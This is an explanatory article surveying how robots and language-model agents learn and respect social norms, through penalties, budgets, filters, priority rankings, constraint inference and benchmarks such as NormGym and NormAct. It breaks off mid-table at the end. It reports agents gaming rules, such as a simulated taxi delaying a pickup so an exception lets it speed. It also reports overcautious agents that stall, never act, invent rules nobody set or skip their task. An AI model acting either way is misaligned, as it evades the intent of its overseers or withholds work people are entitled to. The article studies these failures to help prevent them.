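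Suppose a quarter of the robot's visits to the pharmacy meet a 60-second queue and the others meet none. The budget is 0.05 violations per visit, the step size is 10 and the penalty starts at 5. In each batch, the robot follows the best policy for the current penalty:

| Batch | Penalty | What the robot does at a queue | Violations per visit | Change in penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | pushes in | 0.25 | 10 × (0.25 − 0.05) = +2 |
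| 2 | 7 | waits | 0 | 10 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | waits | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | either, as both cost 6 points | | |

If the robot waits when the costs are equal, the penalty falls to 5.5, the robot pushes in again, and the penalty rises to 7.5. From then on, the robot pushes in during one of every five batches, so its long-run average is 0.25 / 5 = 0.05, which exactly equals the budget.

No single value of the penalty produces this result. Below 6 the robot always pushes in, above 6 it never does, and at 6 both choices score the same, so it has no reason to push in exactly one time in five. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. No fixed weighting of the three rewards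 ensures that it learns to do so. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent meets its limits in the long run if the penalty keeps changing while the agent acts. Their method therefore trains one policy that takes the current penalty as an input, and keeps updating the penalty after training.

If engineers instead freeze the policy when training ends, the robot's behavior depends on the penalty at that moment. At a penalty of 5.5, the reception robot pushes into every queue and exceeds its budget fivefold, while at 6.5 it never pushes in.

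With a step size of 1 instead of 10, the robot would push in for five batches before the penalty reached 6. Such swings are a known problem in larger systems, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a remedy that also adjusts the penalty according to the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing.

### Is a budget better than a well-chosen price?

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue, partly on practical grounds, that engineers should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. An adjustable penalty reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes tried. It also gave an accuracy of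 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked, but each attempt requires another training run.

Another of their reasons for using limits is accountability. If the limit is one visit in twenty, a clinic manager can check the robot's log to see whether it pushed in more often than that. Nobody can check the robot's behavior against a penalty of 8, and an engineer who lowers the penalty to 5 appears only to be tuning the software.

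Some evidence comes from *SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which trained a simulated robot to cross a 12-metre square containing 20 people who did not react to it. It put a buffer around each person's current position and next two predicted positions, and widened the buffers around the predicted positions when recent predictions had been less accurate. A budget limited the robot's total intrusion into these buffers to about 0.16 metres per trip.

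| Training | Trips completed | Time spent intruding on people's paths | Average trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No term for intrusions | 94.1% | 8.8% | 13.4 s |
| Fixed penalty for intrusions | 94.9% | 6.7% | 13.5 s |
| Budget for intrusions | 96.9% | 2.7% | 17.5 s |
| Budget for collisions | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9 s |

The robot with a budget for intrusions was the most polite, though its trips took 30% longer than with the fixed penalty. Yao and colleagues tried only one size of fixed penalty, however, and a budget works by adjusting the size of the penalty. A larger fixed penalty might have done as well, so the comparison shows only that the budget gave a better trade-off without a search over penalty sizes.

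The last row shows that the choice of what to count also matters. The robot collided in 5.7% of tests, although the limit was 3%. Yao and colleagues explain that a collision comes only at the end of a trip, and the learner gets little information about which earlier action caused it, whereas it gets feedback on an intrusion immediately.

A robot that meets its budget in training may exceed it in other conditions. When a fifth of the simulated people could walk at up to 2 metres per second, faster than anyone in training, the robot's intrusion time rose from 2.7% to 6.8%, still lower than the 12.1% with a fixed penalty. A follow-up, *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), also reports an advantage over earlier methods when people moved in groups.

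### What an average permits

With a budget of 0.05, the reception robot may push in on an average of five visits in every hundred, and this low average does not help the people it pushes past. The robot will also push in where it gains most. Suppose one visit in twenty meets a 90-second queue and four in twenty meet a 60-second queue. The best policy within the budget is to push into every 90-second queue and wait in every 60-second one, which is what the robot did with a fixed penalty of 8.

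A fixed penalty and a budget lead to different behavior when conditions change. Suppose the robot finds a 90-second queue on half its visits during a flu outbreak. With the fixed penalty, it pushes in on all of those visits. With a budget, the penalty rises to about 9 and the average returns to 0.05 push-ins per visit, provided the software is still updating the penalty.

A limit on average discomfort can also favour a mix of extremes over a compromise. Suppose the robot again has three routes past a group of people: straight through (no delay, discomfort 10), slightly to one side (delay 6, discomfort 6) and all the way round (delay 10, no discomfort). If average discomfort is limited to 6, the robot could always take the middle route. But going straight through on 60% of trips and all the way round on the rest gives the same average discomfort and reduces the average delay to 4. With a limit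 of 6 on each trip, the robot could not go straight through and would take the middle route.

Some researchers set limits for individual states by training a network that gives each state its own penalty. In earlier methods of this kind, the network made the penalty swing more and could wrongly penalise acceptable states close to bad ones. For example, a robot might avoid standing beside a queue as well as in the middle of it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a more stable way to train such a network.

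Setting the budget to zero does not solve the problem if the robot sometimes breaks the norm by mistake, because every accident raises the penalty and nothing lowers it. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a penalty that keeps growing often means no policy can meet the limit, so the growth is at least a useful warning.

### Blocking forbidden actions

A filter removes forbidden actions from the robot's choices, so no gain can justify them. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes an earlier system of this kind, called a normative supervisor. At each step it works as follows:

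1. The supervisor translates the facts of the situation and the norms into statements of logic.
2. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid.
3. The agent chooses the best remaining action for its task.

With such a filter, the reception robot would wait in the 90-second queue as reliably as in the 60-second one. The filter also works with an already trained policy, but that policy may fit it badly. A robot that learned to push in has no reason to avoid the pharmacy's busiest hour. If it arrives then, the filter makes it wait, and it loses time it could have saved by coming earlier. Yao and colleagues similarly object that filters for robots in crowds correct individual actions without improving what the robot has learned.

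Sometimes every action is forbidden. Suppose the robot stops in the waiting room and a queue forms around it. Driving off in any direction cuts through the queue, and standing still blocks it. A filter that only removes actions would leave the robot with none. The supervisor therefore has a "lesser evil" module, which scores each action by how much of the set of norms it violates and allows only the actions with the lowest score. If standing still also blocks a fire exit, for instance, driving off slowly violates fewer norms. But counting violations can mislead, because blocking a fire exit matters more than brushing past several people.

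The robot should leave before the queue closes around it, but a filter checks only the next action. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) notes that an agent in earlier work by Neufeld broke norms in dead ends it could have avoided.

Neufeld's 2022 paper moves the theorem prover into training. The agent may choose any action, but it receives a penalty whenever the prover finds that the action was forbidden, so it can learn to avoid situations that lead to violations. In a version of Pac-Man, this worked whatever the size of the penalty, because the agent kept separate scores for the norms and the task.

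### Putting norms before the task

With separate scores, a robot can rank its objectives instead of adding them up. For each action, it estimates how many violations and how much task reward to expect from then on. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one among them with the highest expected reward.

Alcaraz gives the example of a self-driving taxi that has to pick up a customer. Stopping on the road is forbidden because there is a parking spot nearby, and the speed limit is 50 km/h.

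| Action | Expected violations | Expected task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop on the road | 1 | 100 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 1 | 80 |

The taxi first discards stopping and driving at 70 km/h. It then drives at 50 km/h, and would do so even if stopping earned a million points. Because the estimates include later violations, a robot using this method can also avoid dead ends.

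When outcomes are uncertain, a strict ranking can stop a robot from acting at all, because any action might break the top rule. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage, because every journey carries some risk of a collision and staying parked there carries none. A reception robot whose highest priority was to avoid interrupting people would likewise never speak.

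One remedy is a tolerance margin. Suppose the robot can choose among three actions, with these expected results:

- Action A: no violations and 10 points
- Action B: 1 violation and 20 points
- Action C: 0.2 violations and 15 points

A strict ranking selects A. With a margin of 0.3, the robot keeps both A and C, then selects C. The margin prevents tiny errors in the estimates from ruling out a good action. But it applies separately to each decision, so a robot that accepts a 0.2 risk ten times may commit about two violations. The engineer also has to choose the margin by hand, much as with a penalty.

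### Restraining bolts

Ranking several norms is more complicated because they can conflict with one another as well as with the task. A restraining bolt attaches a reward to each of several temporal logic formulas. In the original version, the agent gains points when its behaviour satisfies a formula.

Rewarding a robot for following norms can backfire. The norm "If someone is waiting, do not push in" is satisfied whenever nobody is waiting, so a robot that earns points for satisfying it could collect them by standing in an empty corridor. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains that in some scenarios an agent will either ignore the norms or procrastinate in this way, regardless of the size of the rewards. Normative restraining bolts therefore subtract points for violations.

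Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) replaced the trial and error of the first version with a calculation. In their ordered normative restraining bolts, the engineer ranks the norms and an algorithm finds the penalties:

1. It computes every policy that would be best for some combination of penalties.
2. From these, it selects the policy that violates the highest-ranked norm least. It settles ties by the next norm, and so on, with the task last.
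3. It calculates the smallest penalties that make this policy the best one.

An agent that learns an optimal policy with these penalties will provably respect the ranking. The agent also learns a separate score for each norm, so an engineer can suspend or restore a norm without retraining the agent.

They demonstrated the method with the same simulated merchant, who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. In one test, the merchant's highest priority was to reach the market before sunset, and the next was to stay out of areas with bandits. The only way to the market led through such an area. The merchant crossed it but avoided another one, even though the route through that second area offered more goods.

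The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. Avoiding dangerous areas was the less important norm but had the larger penalty, presumably because the points for selling goods at the market already gave the merchant a reason to get there. An engineer guessing the penalties might well have given the larger one to missing the deadline.

A second test reused the norms from the first version. The calculated penalty was 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to surrender the goods when attacked. A third test changed the norms partway through. They forbade gathering wood at first, but after 15 steps they permitted the merchant to gather some if it had none. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and took no more after that.

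In these tests, the method could express conflicts, duties that follow a violation, and changing norms, but it has not been shown to work outside a small simulated map. For the two conflicting norms alone, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, and the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of states.

The result is also still a set of fixed penalties, so the guarantee covers only the conditions used to calculate them. If the algorithm were given only 60-second queues, it would set the penalty for pushing in just above 6, and the robot would push into any 90-second queue.

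### Softer rankings in a larger game

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler adapted restraining bolts to neural networks, which can handle far more states. Their agent played Pac-Man in a maze with two ghosts that it could sometimes eat for extra points. One norm forbade eating ghosts. A conflicting, higher-ranked norm required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. In some tests, the agent also had to stop for a turn after eating a ghost.

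The researchers could not feasibly calculate the penalties exactly, so they searched for good ones. They tried 100 combinations for each set of norms and scored the resulting policies on norm violations and game results. Each rank counted ten times as much as the one below it. The ranking is not strict, because a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a small loss on a higher one.

The results with one of the two learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation, were as follows:

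| Norms | Ghosts eaten per game | Games without a ghost eaten in time | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.64 | 72.7% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.005 | | 839 |
| Eat one before 100 points, otherwise none | 1.03 | 3.6% | 909 |
| The same, and stop for a turn afterwards | 1.10 | 3.3% | 1,030 |

In the third row, the agent ate barely more than the one ghost per game that the higher norm required, which is close to ideal for two norms that conflict. But with the same norms, the other algorithm, a deep Q-network, failed to eat a ghost in time in 40.6% of games. It won only 18% of games, compared with 84% without norms. A good set of penalties therefore does not guarantee that a learner will find the policy that scores best under them.

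When the researchers made the ranking stricter, the agent followed the higher norm only slightly better and the lower norm much worse, which supports their case for softening the ranking. However, the search takes a lot of computation. They trained five policies for each combination, and the longest training runs took about five hours each on one processor core, which comes to some 2,500 hours for a single set of norms.

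For the simple rule against eating ghosts, the agents averaged fewer than 0.01 violations per game with either algorithm. An earlier agent with a supervisor that corrected its actions averaged 0.02 to 0.04, in a larger maze where ghosts were easier to avoid. All the agents trained with restraining bolts relied on a program that correctly identified what was happening in the game. A reception robot has no such program, and if it misjudges whose turn it is to speak, it will be penalized for violations it did not commit, and some of its actual violations will go unpenalized.

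### Norm avoidance

Budgets, filters and rankings all depend on a written rule that determines what counts as a violation, so a robot can get around all of them by making sure that an exception applies. Suppose the reception robot may push in only when the clinic is about to close. It could wait in the corridor until five minutes before closing and then go straight to the front, with no violation counted.

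Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and discovered it by accident. In one simulation, a taxi was forbidden to speed unless it was late, and it counted as late if it was carrying a passenger in the evening. There was no penalty for waiting while empty, so the taxi learned to wait until evening to collect its passenger so that it could speed. Alcaraz compares this to people who adopted dogs during COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed outside.

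On Alcaraz's definition, an agent avoids a norm when an exception applies, the agent does what the norm would otherwise forbid, and neither of these excuses holds:

- Something other than the agent triggered the exception, and the agent had no way to reach its goal that complied with the norm.
- The agent triggered the exception while pursuing a goal in a fully compliant way, and it had no compliant way to reach that goal without triggering the exception.

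The printed definition seems to require both excuses at once, but the thesis's examples need only one. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely.

Alcaraz built six small test environments that differ in who triggers the exception, whether a compliant route exists and whether the agent has a second goal. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it can wait at a stop for more passengers, fall behind and then speed. In another, a car may drive on the pavement if the road is blocked, although a longer legal route is available.

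The proposed remedies extend the priority order. The simplest puts avoiding violations first, complying with any norm whose exception the agent itself triggered second, and task reward last. This stops the tram from lingering but doesn't stop the car from using the pavement, because the car did not block the road. A longer version places two more objectives above task reward, first reaching the goals and then complying with norms even when an exception applies. The most permissive version also excuses an agent that triggered an exception while properly pursuing another goal.

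| Method | Correct behaviour, out of six cases |
| --- | --- |
| Maximise reward only | 1 |
| Simplest priority order | 4 |
| With goals and general compliance added | 5 |
| With forgiveness for proper goals | 6 |

The comparison is less impressive than it looks, partly because the agent that maximised reward ignored norms altogether. Its score therefore does not show how often an ordinary norm-following agent would exploit exceptions. Alcaraz also designed the cases and decided which behaviour was correct, and the thesis acknowledges that one of those decisions is debatable. In that case, a household shares energy with its neighbours and happens to become eligible to buy extra energy for itself. If it shouldn't take advantage of this, the method that scored five is the better one. All six environments are tiny and predictable, and the two more elaborate methods need someone to label the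 agent's goals.

### Choosing a method for each norm

None of these studies compared all four methods on the same task, so the kind of norm is the best guide to choosing a method. A penalty suits things the robot must trade off against each other. For example, a slightly late reply and a slight overlap are both minor, and a visitor may reasonably accept more of one for less of the other. Ramirez and colleagues likewise recommend penalties for preferences without a clear threshold.

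A budget suits a norm that the robot will sometimes break by mistake, if someone can say how often is acceptable. The clinic might allow one cut-in per hundred conversations and check the log each week. The engineer can set separate budgets, for example for long and short queues, so that most violations don't fall on the people who are easiest to interrupt or push past.

Filters are best for rules that the robot can check reliably and can always obey. A ban on reading a patient's diagnosis aloud in the waiting room is a good candidate, because the robot can always show the diagnosis privately on its screen instead. A filter on interrupting would be much less reliable, because the robot can only estimate whose turn it is to speak.

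Priority orders are useful when norms conflict and people agree on which matters more. For example, a robot should warn a visitor about a rolling trolley before letting her finish her sentence, however long the sentence is. The ranking needs a margin for small risks, or the robot may do nothing in order to avoid them.

One robot can combine several of these methods. Yao and colleagues kept ordinary rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, and used a budget only for intrusions. The reception robot could filter out private information, rank warnings above turn-taking, keep a budget for cut-ins and use a small penalty for delay.

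## Learning norms that nobody has written down

Budgets, filters and priority orders all need a written rule, but nobody has written down most of the norms at a clinic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the example of how close to stand to someone while talking, a rule that guides people even if it is unwritten. A robot might learn such norms by watching people follow them or react to violations. It might also use a language model, whose training data include descriptions of many similar situations.

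### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, usually an expert's demonstrations. Suppose the robot watches a porter collect prescriptions from the pharmacy counter. She loses 0.1 points for each second of waiting, as the robot does, and she always waits her turn in a 60-second queue. If she is maximising her score, her penalty for pushing in must be at least 6 points, but it could be 7 or 700. A robot that infers a penalty of 7 will wait as she does in 60-second queues but push into a 90-second one.

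Scobee and Sastry (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero for every action "explains" any demonstration, because all behaviour is then optimal. Researchers therefore add assumptions. A common one is that people usually, but not always, choose well, so that the probability of a course of action with total reward *R* is proportional to e<sup>*R*</sup>.

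### What experts never do

Constraint inference treats the reward as known and identifies what the expert avoids. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this assumption by noting that many combinations of rewards and constraints can fit the same demonstrations. When the constraint is a social norm, the known reward can be the task reward the engineer has already written.

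Suppose the porter can carry a parcel to the storeroom straight through the visitors' queue (3 points), along the wall (2 points) or behind the chairs (1 point). The e<sup>*R*</sup> assumption gives these probabilities:

| What the norm forbids | Through the queue | Along the wall | Behind the chairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Going through the queue | 0% | 73% | 27% |
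| Going behind the chairs | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Scobee and Sastry's method starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. It therefore forbids whatever the expert would most probably have done but never did. Suppose a robot watches a porter make ten trips, and the porter walks along the wall every time. Forbidding the route through the queue raises the probability of each trip from 24% to 73%, while forbidding the route behind the chairs raises it only to 27%, so the method forbids the route through the queue first.

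Adding the second constraint would raise the probability to 100%, but the porter may avoid the route behind the chairs only because it is slow. If the method kept adding constraints, it would forbid everything the expert happened not to do. The usual aim is therefore to find the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations well.

The method also requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. If the porter cuts through the queue once in a hundred trips, the robot cannot infer the norm against it. This is a serious limitation for social norms, which people sometimes break.

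For larger problems, a neural network can represent the constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts a training method that alternates between two steps. The first finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The second changes the constraint to separate this policy's behavior from the expert's. If the policy drives through the queue and the porter never does, the updated constraint will forbid driving through the queue.

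Methods of this kind often need trial and error, so the robot may break a norm repeatedly while learning it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use hypothetical violations instead. Their system first learns from expert demonstrations how actions change the robot's situation. It then generates behaviour that is close to the expert's but gets more reward, and treats this as evidence of what the constraint forbids, since the expert did not pursue the extra reward. In simulated control tasks, the method led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from recorded data.

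However, imagined improvements reveal a norm only if following it lowers the expert's reward. If the routes through the queue and around it are equally long, no alternative earns more than going around. Scobee and Sastry's method could still detect this norm, because a porter with no reason to prefer either route would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of going around ten times in a row.

### Norms that apply only sometimes

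A robot waiter should approach guests who want a drink and leave the others alone. An engineer could include every guest's wishes in the robot's state, but ten guests who each do or don't want a drink give 1,024 combinations for every position in the room.

In *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues reduce the work by considering only the norms that apply at the moment. They compute a policy in advance for each set of norms that can apply together, treating sanctions as penalties, and the robot switches between these policies. Switching can trap the robot in a loop if one policy sends it out of a spot and the next sends it back. When the robot detects this loop, it uses a policy computed for both sets of norms at once.

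Someone still has to choose those penalties. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, describes a system that learns them from demonstrations instead. It learns a separate reward function for each norm and a function that weights each norm for the current context. The robot then acts on the weighted sum of the rewards.

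They tested the system in a simulated cocktail party, where a robot had to reach the kitchen, serve guests who wanted something and avoid the rest. With 500 demonstrations, it learned to serve and avoid guests about as well as the demonstrator. Early in training, it approached guests whether or not they wanted service. Training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of guests, but exponentially for three standard methods.

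The demonstrations came from a program, and the robot knew what each guest wanted. The method also assumes that the robot's actions don't affect the context. This assumption may be reasonable for road works or the weather, but not for conversation, because whether a visitor still has the turn to speak depends partly on whether the robot has just interrupted her.

### A norm, a habit or a preference

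A porter who always walks along the wall may be following a norm or may like the view from the window, and her behaviour is the same in both cases. Malle and colleagues note that even sophisticated forms of inverse reinforcement learning don't separate preferences from norms, which people demand that others follow. Watching more people would help a robot discount one porter's quirks, but it might still mistake a shared habit for a norm. For example, if all the staff took milk in their coffee, the robot might wrongly infer a norm against black coffee.

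Comparing someone's behavior across situations can rule out some explanations for it. In one experiment, Scobee and Sastry learned a reward function from recordings of people crossing an empty space, then used later recordings to detect a new obstacle. A clinic robot could similarly watch the porter before opening time, when there is no queue. If she walks along the wall even then, the queue is not the reason. If she does so only when visitors are waiting, the queue affects her route, but she may simply dislike squeezing past people. To learn whether the visitors would mind, the robot needs evidence of their reactions, or it has to ask.

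### Learning from reactions in NormGym

NormGym tests whether an agent can learn a norm from other agents' behaviour and sanctions. The agent being tested is a newcomer in a group of 6 to 10 agents in a simulated café. It has 200 steps to pursue goals such as reaching the counter and leaving, while one hidden norm applies to everybody. Any agent that breaks the norm immediately gets a red cross that all the others can see. At least one scripted agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to learn from.

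At each of the 200 steps, a language model chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm. It then uses its last guess, which it can no longer revise, in three new runs in the café and three in another setting, such as a library. In these new runs, the shortest path always breaks the norm.

The 50 norms are arbitrary. For example, agents may have to leave through the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, queue in a zigzag or allow no more than two agents into a marked zone. Li and colleagues chose such rules so that a model could not succeed by recalling familiar conventions from its training data. Human communities also enforce many arbitrary rules, such as which words are impolite. But ordinary knowledge of manners helps little in NormGym, so a model might do better at a real clinic than its score suggests.

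| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new setting | Goals reached, café |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human performances | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller open models each had a joint success rate of at most 4.0%. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm removed about five-sixths of its failures in the café, so its main difficulty there was working out the norm rather than following it. Results also varied by type of norm. For unusual queue shapes, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.8%.

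The human figure shows that the tasks are solvable, but it doesn't measure how well people usually do. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, an average of four attempts per norm. Li and colleagues counted only the best attempt at each norm, an advantage the models did not have.

### Watching others without learning from them

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. Most human participants said they relied either on what they saw others do or equally on others' behaviour and their own violations.

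In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly guessed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. It kept this guess for 56 steps, during which other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction, and changed it only after receiving a sanction itself. Each of those moves contradicted the guess, although compliance is generally weaker evidence than a sanction because a permitted move fits many possible norms.

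Some models also added rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% were neither part of the norm nor implied by it. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bent to the left but added rules about areas to keep out of and a particular way to leave. A robot that followed such rules might take needless detours, even if it offended nobody.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, judged whether the guesses were correct. Human raters checked 300 of its judgments and agreed or strongly agreed with about 70%. The raters saw the judge's score and reasons first, which may have raised agreement. Joint success does not depend on this judge, because the simulator counts violations.

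### What penalties taught a simpler learner

Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, with a separate network for each norm and a million steps of practice in the café. A completed goal earned 10 points, a step cost 0.1, a collision cost 5 and a violation cost 20. They then repeated the training without the penalties for collisions and violations:

| Network | Penalties | Goals reached | Joint success |
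| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | none | 100% | 6.7% |
| Simple | both | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | none | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | both | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The penalties nearly stopped the networks from doing their task and barely raised joint success. The objective itself was sound, since a planner given the norm completed every task without a violation. The networks did not learn to do this. With penalties, they waited in about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the test runs they waited the whole time. Waiting through a whole 100-step test loses 10 points, half as many as a single violation.

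The comparison removed both penalties at once, so it does not show how much of the damage came from the penalty for breaking norms. An extra reward for moving towards the goal got the networks moving again and raised the share of goals reached to 39.0% and 54.7%. Joint success was then 8.7% and 7.3%, so the networks had become more active but no better at following norms. A penalty for breaking an unwritten norm is of little use if the learner cannot work out which behaviour causes the penalty.

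### Can training improve norm learning?

Li and colleagues next trained a small language model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained a separate version for each of the four families of norms, so every test norm resembled some of the norms used in training. The most successful training combined choosing permitted moves with judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. It raised accuracy on those judgments from 53.4% to 83.6%, but joint success in the full game rose only from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 runs). The model's guesses still hardly changed after it observed other agents.

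Larger models may benefit more from such training, and Li and colleagues list the trained model's small size as a limitation. They also acknowledge that NormGym's norms never change, its sanctions are public and immediate, and its other agents follow scripts. No results for newer models appear to have been published by early December 2026, so the scores may understate what the best current models can do.

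### The cost of learning by offending

A robot that learns norms mainly from its own violations will offend many visitors while it learns. Suppose a clinic has 30 local norms, the robot needs two sanctions to learn each one, and visitors show their annoyance at one violation in four. The robot will then commit about 240 violations before it has learned all the norms. If it moves to a clinic with different norms, it will have to start again. A robot that could learn from watching the receptionist would avoid many of these violations.

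Reactions at a desk are also harder to interpret than a red cross. A visitor may frown because the robot interrupted her or because she has just read her letter. Some people complain readily and others never do, so a robot that learns only from complaints might learn to let assertive visitors finish and to interrupt shy ones.

Malle and colleagues propose that robots make their early mistakes in a game. The robot starts with a list of norms gathered from surveys and sources such as staff manuals. It receives a task and describes what it would do, first in text and later in virtual reality. People from the place where it will work then correct it. They can tell the robot that it has misjudged the situation, that it has missed a norm, or that one norm matters more than another.

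Proposing actions to people and noting their objections is especially useful for learning prohibitions. People who follow a prohibition rarely demonstrate what happens when someone breaks it, and they may not think to mention it. In surveys by Malle and colleagues, participants listed an average of 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene. A receptionist may never think to say "don't drive through the queue", but she will object if the robot proposes doing so. The robot can also ask whether anyone would mind if it took another route, which helps it tell a norm from a habit. Malle and colleagues described this method but did not fully test it.

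### Norms that a language model already knows

A robot that plans with a language model can receive a norm as a sentence in its instructions. In NormGym, where a written norm worked well, the instructions also told the model that each violation would cost 20 points. NormAct instead presents familiar norms in scenes that the model has to interpret from images. As well as leaving the norm unstated, Zhao and colleagues tried a general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", and a specific rule, such as one about using the crosswalk. Across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

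| | Norm unstated | General reminder | Specific rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All norms: followed | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| All norms: joint success | 20.3% | 34.5% | 50.6% |
| Giving way: joint success | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Waiting in a queue: joint success | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Not interrupting: followed | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Not interrupting: joint success | 56.0% | 54.0% | 42.7% |

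A reminder was almost enough to get models to give way, but they still failed about two-thirds of the queue trials when explicitly told not to cut in line. To comply, a model had to go to the end of the queue or wait there, and finding the end of the queue in an image may have been the harder part.

The task was to get directions, which a bystander was free to give. With the specific rule against interrupting, the models followed the norm more often, but in half of all trials they followed it without completing the task. This happened in 12.7% of trials when the norm was not mentioned. An instruction that states only what the robot must not do can evidently make it too cautious, as a heavy penalty can. An engineer might do better to also state whom the robot should approach instead.

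When Zhao and colleagues searched a database of more than 150,000 written norms for the five most relevant to each task and gave them to Gemini 3 Pro, compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. They did not check whether the five norms were relevant, so the gain may have been small because the search worked poorly.

The scene descriptions that raised the same model's compliance to 67.1% were far more useful, but the one for a ball in someone else's bedroom went beyond the facts and included an instruction to consider whether to enter. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from such hints.

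No one at a clinic will write a description of each scene, so Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, NormPredictor, to write a short note about the relevant norm from the image and the goal. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, and its notes raised Gemini 3 Pro's joint success from 19.5% to 46.0%. With these notes, joint success was 74% for not interrupting but only 18% for queues. The training images and test scenes were synthetic, so results in a real waiting room could be worse.

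The choice of language model may also influence which norms a robot follows. The University of Michigan's *Whose Norms?* compared how models weigh a culture's norms against a person's preference. Some models nearly always favoured the cultural norm, while others gave more weight to the preference. If a regular visitor wants the robot to skip the usual greeting, it might therefore do so with one model but greet her anyway with another. The clinic can reduce such differences by writing down the norms it cares about most and when a visitor's wishes should override them.

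## Testing whether a robot respects a norm

Since a robot can earn a high training score without being polite, engineers need a separate test, which has five steps:

1. Put the robot in situations where the norm and the task conflict.
2. Report how often it finishes the task, how often it breaks the norm, and how often it finishes without a violation.
3. Repeat the test with several penalty sizes.
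4. Change the setting.
5. Ask the people affected.

### Situations that reveal a choice

If a robot finds no one waiting at a pharmacy counter, it cannot push in, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it would respect a queue. For NormAct, Zhao and colleagues accept a scene only if the relevant facts are visible, the robot can reach the goal either politely or rudely, the polite course requires different actions from the rude one, and an evaluator can judge the goal and the norm separately. They also store one course of action that reaches the goal and follows the norm, so a failure cannot be due to an impossible scene.

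A test also needs situations where holding back is wrong. A robot that stops talking whenever a visitor makes a sound gets a perfect score on a test made up only of interruptions, so the test should include backchannels, such as "mm-hm", during which the robot should keep talking.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Same Words, Different Actions*, address this with a Chinese-language test called ECHO. It places the same remark in two different conversations. "Oh right, gotta buy soy sauce" is a backchannel if the assistant is already listing groceries that include soy sauce. It is an interruption if the user has just declined to buy anything more and the assistant is offering ribs. A system gets credit only if it acts correctly in both:

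| System | Stopped for interruptions | Kept talking through backchannels | Both right in a pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
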